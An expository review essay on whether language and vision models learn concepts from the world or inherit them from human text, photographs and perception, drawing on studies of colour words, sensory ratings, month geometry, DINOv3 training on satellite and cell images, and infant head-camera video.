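If we treat each row as a list of numbers, orange is 6.6 from both red and yellow, which are 11.3 from each other. Orange therefore falls between them, although nothing in the table describes light. A language model doesn't store such a table, but learning to predict words tends to make it treat words with similar contexts similarly. The counts have this pattern because the writers had looked at blood, sunsets and lemons with human eyes.

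### Colour words and colour vision

An early test, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), compared three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) with CIELAB, a colour coordinate system in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. The researchers used an existing dataset in which 51 American English speakers had named 330 coloured chips. They gave each of the 18 most common colour words, such as "orange", a position in CIELAB by averaging the coordinates of all the chips that people had called by that name.

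They then put the same words into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is orange", and recorded each model's internal activity. They checked whether the colour pairs most alike in the model were also most alike in CIELAB. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, BERT scored 0.24 in its best layer and ELECTRA 0.23. The agreement was weak, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it was not due to chance.

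Much simpler methods did almost as well. FastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23, and raw statistics on which words occur together scored up to 0.17. The results were also close when the researchers trained a probe to predict the CIELAB coordinates. These figures suggest that most of the colour structure was already present in word co-occurrence, although Abdou and colleagues conclude that the large models did markedly better.

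The models matched human vision better for warm colours than for cool ones, which Abdou and colleagues connect to earlier findings that people communicate warm colours more efficiently. The match was worse for colour words that often appear in set phrases, such as "red" in "red tape". Both patterns concern how people talk, and physics doesn't predict either.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* added a third source, the pixels of photographs. The researchers counted how often colours occurred near each other in a standard collection of small photographs, then used the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair to lay out the colours. The result roughly matched the layouts from human perception and two language models. The paper presents this as evidence that its theorem describes real data.

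However, photographs also depend on human vision. A digital camera stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. A camera designed for bees would record ultraviolet. The text and the pixels agree partly because writers have human eyes and engineers designed cameras to suit those eyes.

### Pitch, taste and the colour wheel

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to other senses in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two stimuli were from text descriptions, such as a tone's frequency or a colour's hex code, which lists amounts of red, green and blue. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The table gives the highest correlation with human judgements they report for each sense in their main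 experiment.

| Judgement | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The low score for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human participants agreed at only 0.63. The pitch and consonant judgements were new, so the models could not have memorised them. The other four sets came from published research.

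OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, but the images do not seem to explain its colour score, because its improvement over the other models was about the same for colour as for pitch, taste and consonants. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the hex codes with ordinary colour names, the correlation was still 0.79, so GPT-4 was not just doing arithmetic on the codes. With images of the colours, the correlation was 0.77. Even when the prompt contained only words that people associate with each colour, it was 0.53.

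The colours in this experiment were lights with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometres. Wavelengths form a line from violet to red, but human vision arranges the hues in a circle, because violet and red look fairly similar to people. GPT-4's judgements also formed this colour wheel, so they matched human perception where it differs from the physical order.

Human influence also appears in the models' treatment of the other senses. The consonants were arranged by where in the mouth people produce them. All three models rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do. The octave has a physical basis, since the higher note has twice the frequency of the lower, but Western notation also gives both notes the same letter. A model that reads about music learns both facts.

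Marjieh and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the 330 chips in English and in Russian, which has separate everyday words for dark blue (*sínij*) and light blue (*golubój*). GPT-4's most common answer was *sínij* for 18 chips and *golubój* for 33, while Russian speakers' most common answer was *sínij* for 29 and *golubój* for 26 (Marjieh and colleagues, 2023, preprint). The hex codes were the same in both languages, but GPT-4's categories changed with the language of the prompt.

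Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, note that colour categories are remarkably consistent across languages, though languages do not match exactly in which colours their words cover. Shared mechanisms of perception help to explain the consistency. A text-only model can therefore inherit part of its colour concepts from human vision and part from a particular language, and neither part has to match a division that exists in the world independently of people.

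### What text carries poorly

If models get their concepts from text, they should do worst on whatever people seldom write down. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this over a much wider range of concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, where "grounding" means a connection to the senses or to bodily action. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales, and compared the ratings with existing ones from several thousand people.

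Seven of the scales measure properties that aren't tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant a thing is, how exciting it is and how easily people can imagine it. Six measure how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as smell. The other five measure how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the hands or torso.

Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual people, and people with one another. The table counts the cases where they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people did with one another.

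| Scales | GPT-3.5 and PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 and Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| No named sense or movement | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Senses | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Movement | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM.

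There are good reasons to doubt that images account for most of this. OpenAI and Google have not published enough about their training to separate the effect of images from the effects of more text or larger networks. Pictures convey very little about taste, yet the gap between model–human and human–human agreement on taste fell from 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which its developer trained on text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models gave more human-like sensory ratings, and that GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together.

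All these models are now old, so their scores do not set a limit on what text can teach. The order of difficulty is more informative. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement was hardest partly because people describe it less often. Writers rarely need to say, for example, that picking a flower involves the hand. We would expect this pattern if the models' knowledge depends on what writers chose to mention.

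The scales also measure something narrower than knowledge of the world. How much people experience a flower with their torso is a fact about people as much as about flowers, so a model with excellent knowledge of botany could still fail this test if it had not learned about human bodies. The researchers had to change the wording to ask about "human beings" because the models kept replying that they had no body.

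### Whether object concepts "emerge naturally"

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two models to pick the odd one out of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854 common objects. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. They collected 4.7 million choices from each model and compared these with the same number of human choices.

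The researchers calculated 66 numbers for every object from each set of choices, giving similar numbers to objects that people or models had treated as alike. Many of these 66 dimensions had an obvious meaning, and people and models shared dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. Sorting objects into 18 categories by these numbers was 83.4% accurate using GPT-3.5's choices, 78.3% using Gemini's and 87.1% using people's.

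Some human dimensions had no counterpart in the models, including those for white, red, black, and tubular or rounded shapes. The models also had narrower groupings that people lacked, such as vegetables and headwear. Like the results from Xu and colleagues, this suggests that models capture named categories better than how things look.

Du and colleagues use "naturally" to mean that nobody trained the models to judge similarity in this task. The models' general training was enough, which is a real finding. But that training consisted of human text and, for Gemini, human images. GPT-3.5 made its choices from human-made descriptions of the objects, and the objects were things that people commonly recognise. The result does not show that humanlike concepts would emerge without human data.

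Du and colleagues could not examine the internal activity of GPT-3.5 or Gemini, so they inferred its structure from the models' answers. They then compared similarities based on answers with similarities based on internal activity in models whose internals are public. In Qwen2-VL, which handles images and text, the answers were considerably more humanlike. Similarities based on them correlated with human judgements at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for internal activity. In Llama 3.1, a language model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49.

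Answers can also depend on how the researcher asks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested GPT-3 on 30 concepts with several tasks. GPT-3's similarities from one task explained 69% to 82% of the variation in human results, but less than half of the variation in its own results on the other tasks. This is easier to explain if GPT-3 had learned how people tend to answer each kind of question than if it had a single stable set of concepts.

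### Months in a circle

These experiments compare models with people, so the cause of the similarity has to be inferred. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) instead calculate what a model should learn from word statistics. Their main example is the months, which language models represent in order around a circle, with December next to January.

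The calculation uses simple word-embedding models, which give each word a list of numbers and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Training makes the dot product of two lists approximately equal to the PMI of the two words. In Wikipedia, the PMI of two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so that for months i and j

PMI(i, j) ≈ C(number of months between i and j),

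where C is some function that falls as the interval grows. January and February therefore have about the same PMI as November and December. If we write out the values for all twelve months in a square table, each row is the row above it moved along by one place. Mathematicians have long known that any such table can be broken down into waves. It follows that, after a suitable rotation, month m (with January as 0) has the coordinates

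(a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …).

The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on come from C, and the slowest wave is the largest. The first two coordinates put January at (a₁, 0), April at (0, a₁), July at (−a₁, 0) and October at (0, −a₁), so these months lie on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions closely match both word embeddings and the internal activity of large language models. A similar argument explains why historical years lie along a curve and why a linear probe can recover the locations of cities.

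The months still formed a circle in the right order after the researchers deleted all the statistics on how often month names occur together. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often with "December" and "beach" with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The work explains in detail how models inherit structure from text, at least for simple word-embedding models. But it does not explain why the text has these statistics. The same geometry can come from astronomy or from custom. The Earth's orbit produces the seasons, while the division of the year into twelve months is a convention. The link between "ski" and "December" also reflects where most of the writers live, because December is summer in Australia. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle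 too, although the seven-day week is a human institution.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and tests it on two very different subjects. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two chords occur together depends mostly on their musical relationship, whatever the key. A perfectly symmetrical version of these statistics explained 82% of the variation in the real ones. The theory predicted the arrangement of the chords almost exactly, including the circle of fifths, in which musicians place closely related keys side by side.

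Storan and colleagues also recovered approximate positions of stars and other objects on the celestial sphere from only four old astronomy books, which total about 131,000 words and word fragments. The average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is within the range that the theory predicts for so little text. They found the corresponding pattern inside five of the seven large language models they examined.

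The same mathematics describes Bach's harmony, which is a human practice, and the positions of the stars, which no writer decided. We therefore can't tell from the shape of a representation whether it follows the world or a convention. For the stars, we can tell because telescopes measure their positions independently of the text. But the sphere gives directions as seen from Earth, so two stars that are close together on it may be at very different distances.

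### A record of the world or of human concepts

Text could be a record of the world as humans sense it, so a model that reads enough of it would learn about the world indirectly. It could also be mainly a record of human concepts, which may or may not match divisions in nature. The star positions favour the first explanation, and weekdays and the Russian blues favour the second. Colour is harder to classify because light is physical and its wavelengths lie along a line, but human vision arranges hues in a circle.

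Marjieh and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which explorers reach a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only an archive of text, and try to work out from it how the inhabitants perceived things. If the inhabitants had eyes like a bee's, their text would presumably give a different arrangement of colours from ours, even if they had written about the same flowers. The text would reflect both the flowers and the inhabitants' eyes, and the explorers would need other evidence to separate the two influences.

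Research on people blind from birth can show how much language conveys about colour. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports research at Johns Hopkins University in which blind people, like sighted people, understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. These findings challenge the philosopher John Locke's view that people blind from birth could never truly understand colour. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that people with that condition connect colours with emotions much as others do, and attributed this to language and knowledge.

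Researchers disagree about how much blind people learn about colour from language. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that it does not help them learn the typical colours of animals. Blind people have human brains, other senses and conversations with sighted people, so they are not equivalent to a model that has only read text.

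People may also make similar judgements while representing the concepts differently. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reviews evidence that blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically. But blind people's brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to either "freedom", which nobody can see, or "rain", which they can feel.

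The studies of blind people make it more plausible that a text-only model could learn the colour wheel from language. They do not decide between the two readings of text, because both predict that sighted people's language will pass on sighted people's colours. A better test would use a real difference that human senses miss, such as the ultraviolet patterns that bees see on some flowers. Researchers could train a model on everyday writing that never mentions ultraviolet light, then check whether it separates flowers with these patterns from flowers without them. If text mainly records human concepts, the model should not be able to separate them. But writers may have mentioned which flowers attract bees without knowing why. A model that used such remarks to separate the flowers would have learned something about the world that none of the writers had a concept for.

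## Vision models trained on different labels and images

With image models, researchers can change or remove some of the human contribution to training and keep the rest, whereas they cannot take the human text away from a language model. They can replace the categories a network learns, train it without categories, or train it on pictures very different from the photos people usually take. If a network's concepts resemble people's because of choices people made about its training, these changes should weaken the resemblance.

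### Labels and judgements of similarity

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of the image models then available with human judgements. The researchers used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people to the odd-one-out task that Du and colleagues later gave to models, with pictures of the same 1,854 objects. For each set of three pictures, they found the two with the most similar representations in a model and counted the third as the model's answer.

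Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. Perfect agreement is impossible because people disagree with each other. Almost everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious answer. The best achievable score, estimated from repeated answers to the same questions, is about 67%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a model recognises objects and how closely it agrees with people. The correlation between agreement and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 0.10. Larger networks agreed with people no more than smaller ones did. Agreement also varied little between designs trained with the same objective, but it varied substantially when networks of a single design had different objectives.

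The training data also mattered. The researchers fitted a linear transformation to some of the human answers, then tested it on objects not used in the fitting. After this step, the models with the largest and most varied training data agreed with people 60% to 61.5% of the time, more than the models trained on ImageNet. Most of these models were trained on captioned images, which suggests that human language helped. However, one trained on Google's very large collection of labelled images did equally well, so the number or variety of images could also explain the result. Among the models trained on captions, increasing the number of images from 400 million to 6.6 billion made little difference.

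These results count against a simple version of the capacity argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which predicts that larger networks come closer to a common representation. If people are close to it too, larger networks should agree more with people. The models tested are older, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

The models did well on food and animals but poorly on objects connected with sport or royalty. The models with the largest training sets did much better than the rest on sport. A racket, a helmet and a pair of skates look little alike but are connected by a human activity. A network needs some evidence of that activity to group them as people do, and human captions and labels are a likely source.

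### Categories that matter to people

The best-known version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog, but none for people. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) asked whether training a network on categories closer to everyday human concerns would make it more like the brain. They started with the nouns that occur most often in American film and television subtitles, and favoured those that people rate as concrete. The resulting dataset, ecoset, has 1.5 million images in 565 categories, including *man*, *woman* and *child*.

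The researchers trained two network designs on ecoset and on ImageNet, with ten copies of each to allow for random variation. They then compared the networks with brain activity measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Training on ecoset rather than ImageNet improved the match with higher visual cortex, where responses depend on what an object is. The networks' final layers accounted for up to 17 percentage points more of the explainable variation there. The researchers call the benefits modest. They found no consistent difference in early visual areas, which respond to simpler features such as edges.

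The improvement was greatest for people and animals. More exposure to them can't explain this, because they make up only 19% of ecoset's pictures, compared with 39% of ImageNet's. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that the choice of categories and their level of detail mattered, since ecoset uses the label "dog" where ImageNet uses the breed. But only 12.7% of ecoset's images also appear in ImageNet, so the datasets differ in their pictures as well as their labels. The benefit remained when both datasets had equal numbers of images and categories, but this control doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the pictures.

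Mehrer and colleagues also found that ecoset networks agreed better with human judgements of similarity. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests, however, ecoset networks did worse than ImageNet networks of the same design. The disagreement may come from the test items. Mehrer and colleagues used 92 objects from diverse categories, while the main test in the later work covered 1,854 nameable objects. If ecoset mainly improves how a network represents people and animals, the benefit could fail to show up in a test with relatively few of them.

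*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024) tests the effect of labels more directly. Parts of the human visual system treat objects shaped like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug, much like real animals. The researchers retrained one network to group such objects with animals and another to group them with ordinary objects. The first network's representations had a correlation of 0.18 with activity in the front part of the brain's object-recognition pathway, compared with 0.11 for the second network and 0.08 for a standard ImageNet network.

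These correlations are low, but the network that matched the brain best had learned the human tendency to group a cow-shaped mug with animals, which goes against the biological division between animals and artefacts. A closer match with the brain therefore need not mean a closer match with the divisions that exist in nature.

### Learning without labels

If labels were the main source of the resemblance, removing them should reduce it sharply. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, tested this with self-supervised learning, which uses no labels for the kind of object in each picture. Their network received five altered versions of each ImageNet picture, made by cropping, resizing and changing the colours. Training made the network's representations of these five versions more similar to each other and less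 similar to those of other pictures it had recently processed.

Pictures of the same kind of object still ended up near each other. Konkle and Alvarez measured this by assigning each picture the most common category among its 200 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. The assigned category, one of 1,000, was correct 37.3% of the time. A network of the same design trained with labels reached 58.8%, and an untrained network reached 3.5%.

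The networks trained without labels matched fMRI recordings as well as those trained with labels. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the networks without labels did better or the difference was not statistically significant. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the networks with labels were never significantly better. Both kinds of network left much of the response to everyday inanimate objects unexplained. In the most advanced of the three visual regions tested, the networks without labels explained 32% of the explainable variation, and those with labels explained 28%.

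Labels can therefore change how closely a network resembles the brain, as the cow-shaped mug illustrates, but a network trained without them can reach a similar level of resemblance. Konkle and Alvarez conclude that the visual system could learn useful representations from the structure of natural images, without any pressure to learn categories. However, the images in their experiment came from ImageNet, whose makers had gathered pictures to illustrate named categories, so human categories still influenced the training data even though the network never saw the names.

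### What the photographer contributes

Photographer bias is the difference between the pictures people take and the views a camera would record if nobody aimed it. People centre the subject, move closer to it, leave out distractions and delete failed shots. Konkle and Alvarez note that ImageNet shows objects centred and at fairly close range, and suggest that such views may be critical for learning features relevant to objects.

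A simplified version of their training method shows how a photographer's framing can partly substitute for a label. Suppose we take two random crops from a picture, each half as wide and half as tall as the original, and train a network to represent both crops similarly. Every crop of this size includes the centre of the picture. If the photographer has put a dog there, both crops will contain part of it, and the network will learn to treat the dog's ear and back as belonging together.

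Now suppose nobody aimed the camera, and a small dog happens to stand halfway up the picture and a quarter of the way in from the left. Each crop has a 1 in 2 chance of including that point, so both include it only 1 time in 4. If the dog stands a tenth of the way in from both the left and bottom edges, the chance is 1 in 25 for one crop and 1 in 625 for both. Most of the time, the network has to match a crop containing the dog with one of only grass, or match two crops of grass.

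Real training methods use crops of many sizes, so the effect will be weaker than in this example. But it follows from the method that centred pictures give the network information about which parts of the scene form one object. The photographer supplied that information by pointing the camera at the dog. The dog is a real object regardless, because its parts move together whether or not anyone photographs it, and a network could in principle learn this from video. The photographer's choice determines which of the real things in a scene the network learns about most easily.

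Comparisons between existing image collections don't isolate this influence. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024) used two network designs and four training sets. Networks trained on ImageNet, the smallest set at about a million pictures, predicted neural activity in primates better than those trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, 400 million captioned pictures or 1.8 million pictures of places. ImageNet's focus on single objects might explain its advantage, but the sets also came with different labels or captions, and people took the pictures in all of them.

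*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) similarly found that networks trained on ImageNet predicted activity in V4, an intermediate visual area of the monkey brain, better than networks trained on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes. Indoor scenes contain few animals and a limited range of objects, so the difference could come from what the pictures show as easily as from how someone framed them.

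ImageNet also differs from what people normally see. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) reports that networks trained on ImageNet develop very few units that respond selectively to bodies, whereas the human brain has extensive areas that do. The paper suggests that ImageNet may contain too little variety in posture and social interaction. It recommends experiments that change the images while keeping the network design and training objective the same.

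### Everyday photographs, satellite images and cells

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three DINOv3 networks from scratch, each on 10 million images of a different type. DINOv3 is a family of image models from Meta that learn without labels, partly by matching different crops of the same picture. All three networks had 300 million parameters, 24 layers and the same training settings.

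- Everyday photographs. These came from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. The 10 million were a random sample of a set of 1.7 billion, which Meta had selected from about 17 billion.
- Satellite images. These show the ground from directly above, with each pixel covering 0.6 metres. A car is about seven pixels long, and a person seen from above is roughly a single pixel.
- Cell images. These are microscope pictures in which fluorescent markers reveal structures such as the nucleus and the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy.

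The researchers then gave all three networks pictures that people had viewed during brain recordings. Eight people had each seen 10,000 natural scenes during fMRI. Four others had viewed 22,500 pictures of objects during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. MEG locates activity less precisely than fMRI but can follow faster changes, within a fraction of a second.

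### The three scores

Raugel and colleagues measured the match between a network and the brain in three ways. The encoding score tests how well the network's activity predicts the brain's. Let X be a table with one row of network activity for each picture, and Y the corresponding table of brain measurements. The researchers look for a table of weights W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights to keep the prediction from fitting random noise, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The researchers fit W on four fifths of the pictures and calculate the correlation between predicted and measured responses on the remaining fifth. They repeat this until each fifth has been the test set, then average the correlations.

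The spatial score measures how similar the order in which the network processes pictures is to the brain's. Visual signals reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, and later stages are mostly further forward. For each brain region, the researchers find the network layer that best predicts its activity, then correlate that layer's depth with the region's distance from V1. The score is high if V1 best matches an early layer and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, best matches a late one.

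The temporal score makes the same kind of comparison with time. For each layer, the researchers find the time after the picture appears at which that layer best predicts the MEG signal. If early layers best match the first responses and deep layers best match the later ones, the score is close to 1.

The largest DINOv3 network has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion everyday images. Training raised its average encoding score across the brain from 0.03 to 0.09. In the best-predicted location the score reached 0.45, which corresponds to about 20% of the variation in the measured response. Noise in the recordings lowers these scores, so they understate how well the network matches the brain. The spatial score rose from below zero to about 0.4, and the temporal score rose to 0.96, although a figure caption gives 0.84.

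The spatial score depends heavily on how one measures a region's place in the order. When Raugel and colleagues replaced distance from V1 with an established map that runs from sensory regions to regions that combine many kinds of information, the score still rose during training, from −0.32 to a final value of only 0.13.

### What the three networks learned

Training increased all three scores for all three types of image. For example, a network trained only on images of stained cells became better at predicting how a human brain responds to ordinary photographs. Raugel and colleagues infer that the networks learned some visual features common to very different kinds of image. They describe the networks trained on satellite and cell images as partly converging with early visual areas, and think simple statistics shared across environments are enough to produce this.

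This is the experiment's best evidence that the world influences models other than through human photographs. Edges, corners and repeated textures occur in cells, coastlines and kitchens, so an early stage of vision that detects them will be useful almost anywhere. But these features are far simpler than concepts such as *dog* or *chair*, which these networks could not have learned from satellite or cell images.

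Everyday photographs gave the highest score on all three measures. The advantage appeared in both V1 and Brodmann area 45, a prefrontal region far from the early visual areas. A revised version of the paper, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2026), reports the advantage in all 15 brain regions studied.

The size of the advantage is harder to judge. Both versions of the paper plot the scores for each image type without giving the numbers, and report that the differences are significant at p < 0.001. With eight people in the fMRI recordings, the test the researchers describe for comparisons across people cannot produce a p-value below about 0.004. The reported values must therefore come from comparing something smaller than a person, perhaps locations in the brain, so they don't show how reliably the advantage would appear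 in other people. The researchers also describe only one network for each image type, whereas Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of each of their networks.

The encoding score also allows researchers to reweight the network's features to fit the brain data. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, found that this reweighting contributed substantially to the match between nine network designs and higher visual cortex. In the DINOv3 experiment, the weights came from human brain responses to ordinary photographs. The cell network wasn't trained on such photographs, but the researchers still used human responses to them to select among its features. Its score therefore measures what researchers can extract from its representation with the help of human data. A comparison without reweighting,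 like the one Mehrer and colleagues used, would be a stricter test of whether the network's own similarities between images resemble human ones.

### What the comparison separates

The three networks have the same design, objective and number of training images, and none was trained with labels, so the differences between them must come from the images themselves. But the sets of images differ in several ways at once.

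| Training images | What they show | What determines the view |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | People, objects, rooms and streets | Mostly a person with a camera |
| Satellite images | The ground from above | The satellite's path and random sampling |
| Cell images | Stained cells | A microscope and a biologist's choice of sample and markers |

Everyday photographs show people's surroundings at the scale and from the angles at which people see them. They also reflect what people found worth photographing. The other two sets lack both properties, so the experiment does not show which one produced the advantage. If familiarity with rooms and faces is enough, a network could become more like the human brain by learning from the same surroundings, even if nobody chose what to photograph. If those choices matter, part of the resemblance comes from human judgments about what deserves attention.

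The other two sets also reflect human influence. Satellite images show roads, fields and roofs, all made by people. The cell images depend on fluorescent markers that biologists developed to make particular structures visible, usually ones they had already named. The stain would have made it considerably easier for a network to learn to represent the nucleus as a distinct object. Still, neither set was selected for the everyday objects that people viewed during the brain recordings.

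The test pictures are everyday photographs, like the third network's training images, whereas the satellite and cell networks were never trained on images of this kind. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 version that this could explain the third network's advantage. They leave open whether the advantage reflects simple properties such as natural colours and textures, or the meaning of what the photographs show.

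The advantage in V1 suggests that simple image properties account for at least some of the overall advantage. To predict responses to edges, a network needs features suited to the contrasts and colours of ordinary photographs, but it doesn't need a concept of a chair. The advantage in prefrontal cortex could have the same origin, since later layers build on earlier ones and poorly suited early features may affect all of them.

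How well a network predicts brain responses can depend heavily on its familiarity with the test images. Bosch and colleagues cite a study in which networks that predicted responses to natural scenes well failed on synthetic images. They also note that the natural scenes in the fMRI recordings fall into relatively few subject categories, and that participants kept their eyes on the centre of each picture. Photographers tend to put their subject there, so the brain recordings partly reflect photographer bias.

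Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer evidence for the more realist interpretation. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or separate patterns of variation, in networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that many networks shared best matched the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. This suggests that the resemblance does not depend on the peculiarities of each network's training.

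But many networks can share a dimension because their training pictures have something in common, an objection that Bosch and colleagues raise to convergence studies in general. A useful next step would be to look for Chen and Bonner's shared dimensions in the networks trained on satellite and cell images. Raugel and colleagues' three scores indicate that those networks learned something relevant to the brain, but not which features they learned.

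### The missing camera

The experiment needs a fourth network to separate the effect of subject matter from the effect of human selection. Its training images would show the same streets and rooms as the everyday photographs, but from cameras that no person aimed. Researchers could place the cameras at random points, turn them in random directions and record at random times. Many pictures would show a wall, half a table or the back of someone's coat.

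Suppose, with invented numbers, that the encoding score is 0.09 for the network trained on photographs, 0.08 for the network trained on unaimed pictures and 0.06 for the satellite network. The change of surroundings and viewpoint would account for the 0.02 difference between the satellite and unaimed networks, and human selection would account for the 0.01 difference between the unaimed and photograph networks. If the unaimed network scored only 0.06, selection would account for the whole advantage of photographs over satellite images. If it scored 0.09, there would be no sign that selection mattered for this measure.

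A camera that records in all directions at once would make the comparison cleaner. From each recording, the researchers could cut one view at random and ask a person to choose another. Both views would share the same place, moment, lens and light, so training one network on the chosen views and another on the random ones would isolate the effect of framing. Photographers also choose where to place the camera and when to record, which this design would leave out. A further set of ordinary photographs from the same places could measure those choices.

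The researchers would also need brain recordings of people looking at both well-framed photographs and unaimed pictures. If the recordings used only well-framed photographs, the network trained on such photographs would have the advantage of familiarity. If each network did best on its own type of picture, familiarity would be the likely explanation. If the network trained on human-chosen views did better on both types, it would have learned something about human vision that the network trained on random views had not. Raugel and colleagues propose a related test, which would record people's brain activity as they view images from outside ordinary human surroundings.

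Unaimed pictures would probably be less informative than photographs, because successive views of walls and ceilings are repetitive. Ten million of them might contain fewer distinct objects than ten million photographs, so a network trained on them could score lower just because it saw too few examples. Training each network on several amounts of data would help test this. If the network trained on unaimed pictures caught up when it received more of them, photographers' choices would have made learning faster without changing what the network eventually learned. A gap that persisted at every dataset size would be better evidence that human selection shapes the representation.

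If this fourth network succeeded, it would show that a learner can acquire a concept such as *chair* from human surroundings without a photographer choosing what it sees. It would not show that *chair* is a category that exists in nature independently of people, because people built those surroundings. Footage from head cameras worn by infants comes closer to being unselected than Instagram photos do, but infants still turn their heads, and therefore the camera, towards faces and toys.

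## Infant head cameras and newborn chicks

A camera on an infant's head records whatever the infant faces, and nobody composes or captions the pictures. The best-known collection of such video, SAYCam, comes from three children, called S, A and Y, who wore head cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of about six months and two and a half years. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) showed that networks could learn useful visual representations from this footage without labels. A newer collection, introduced in *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), has since grown to 2,701 hours from 51 children. Newborn chicks allow a stricter experiment, because researchers can control everything a chick has ever seen.

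### Kinds of thing without labels

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks on each child's video separately and on all the videos together. The self-supervised training used altered copies of the same frame, much as in Konkle and Alvarez's experiment. They then gave the networks nine tests, such as naming the object in a photograph, recognising a kind of place and outlining objects. For most tests, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's activity using labelled examples. The table gives each network's average score as a percentage of what the same design achieved after training on all of ImageNet.

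| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet (1.28 million photographs) | 100 |
| YouTube clips of people's activities, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6 |

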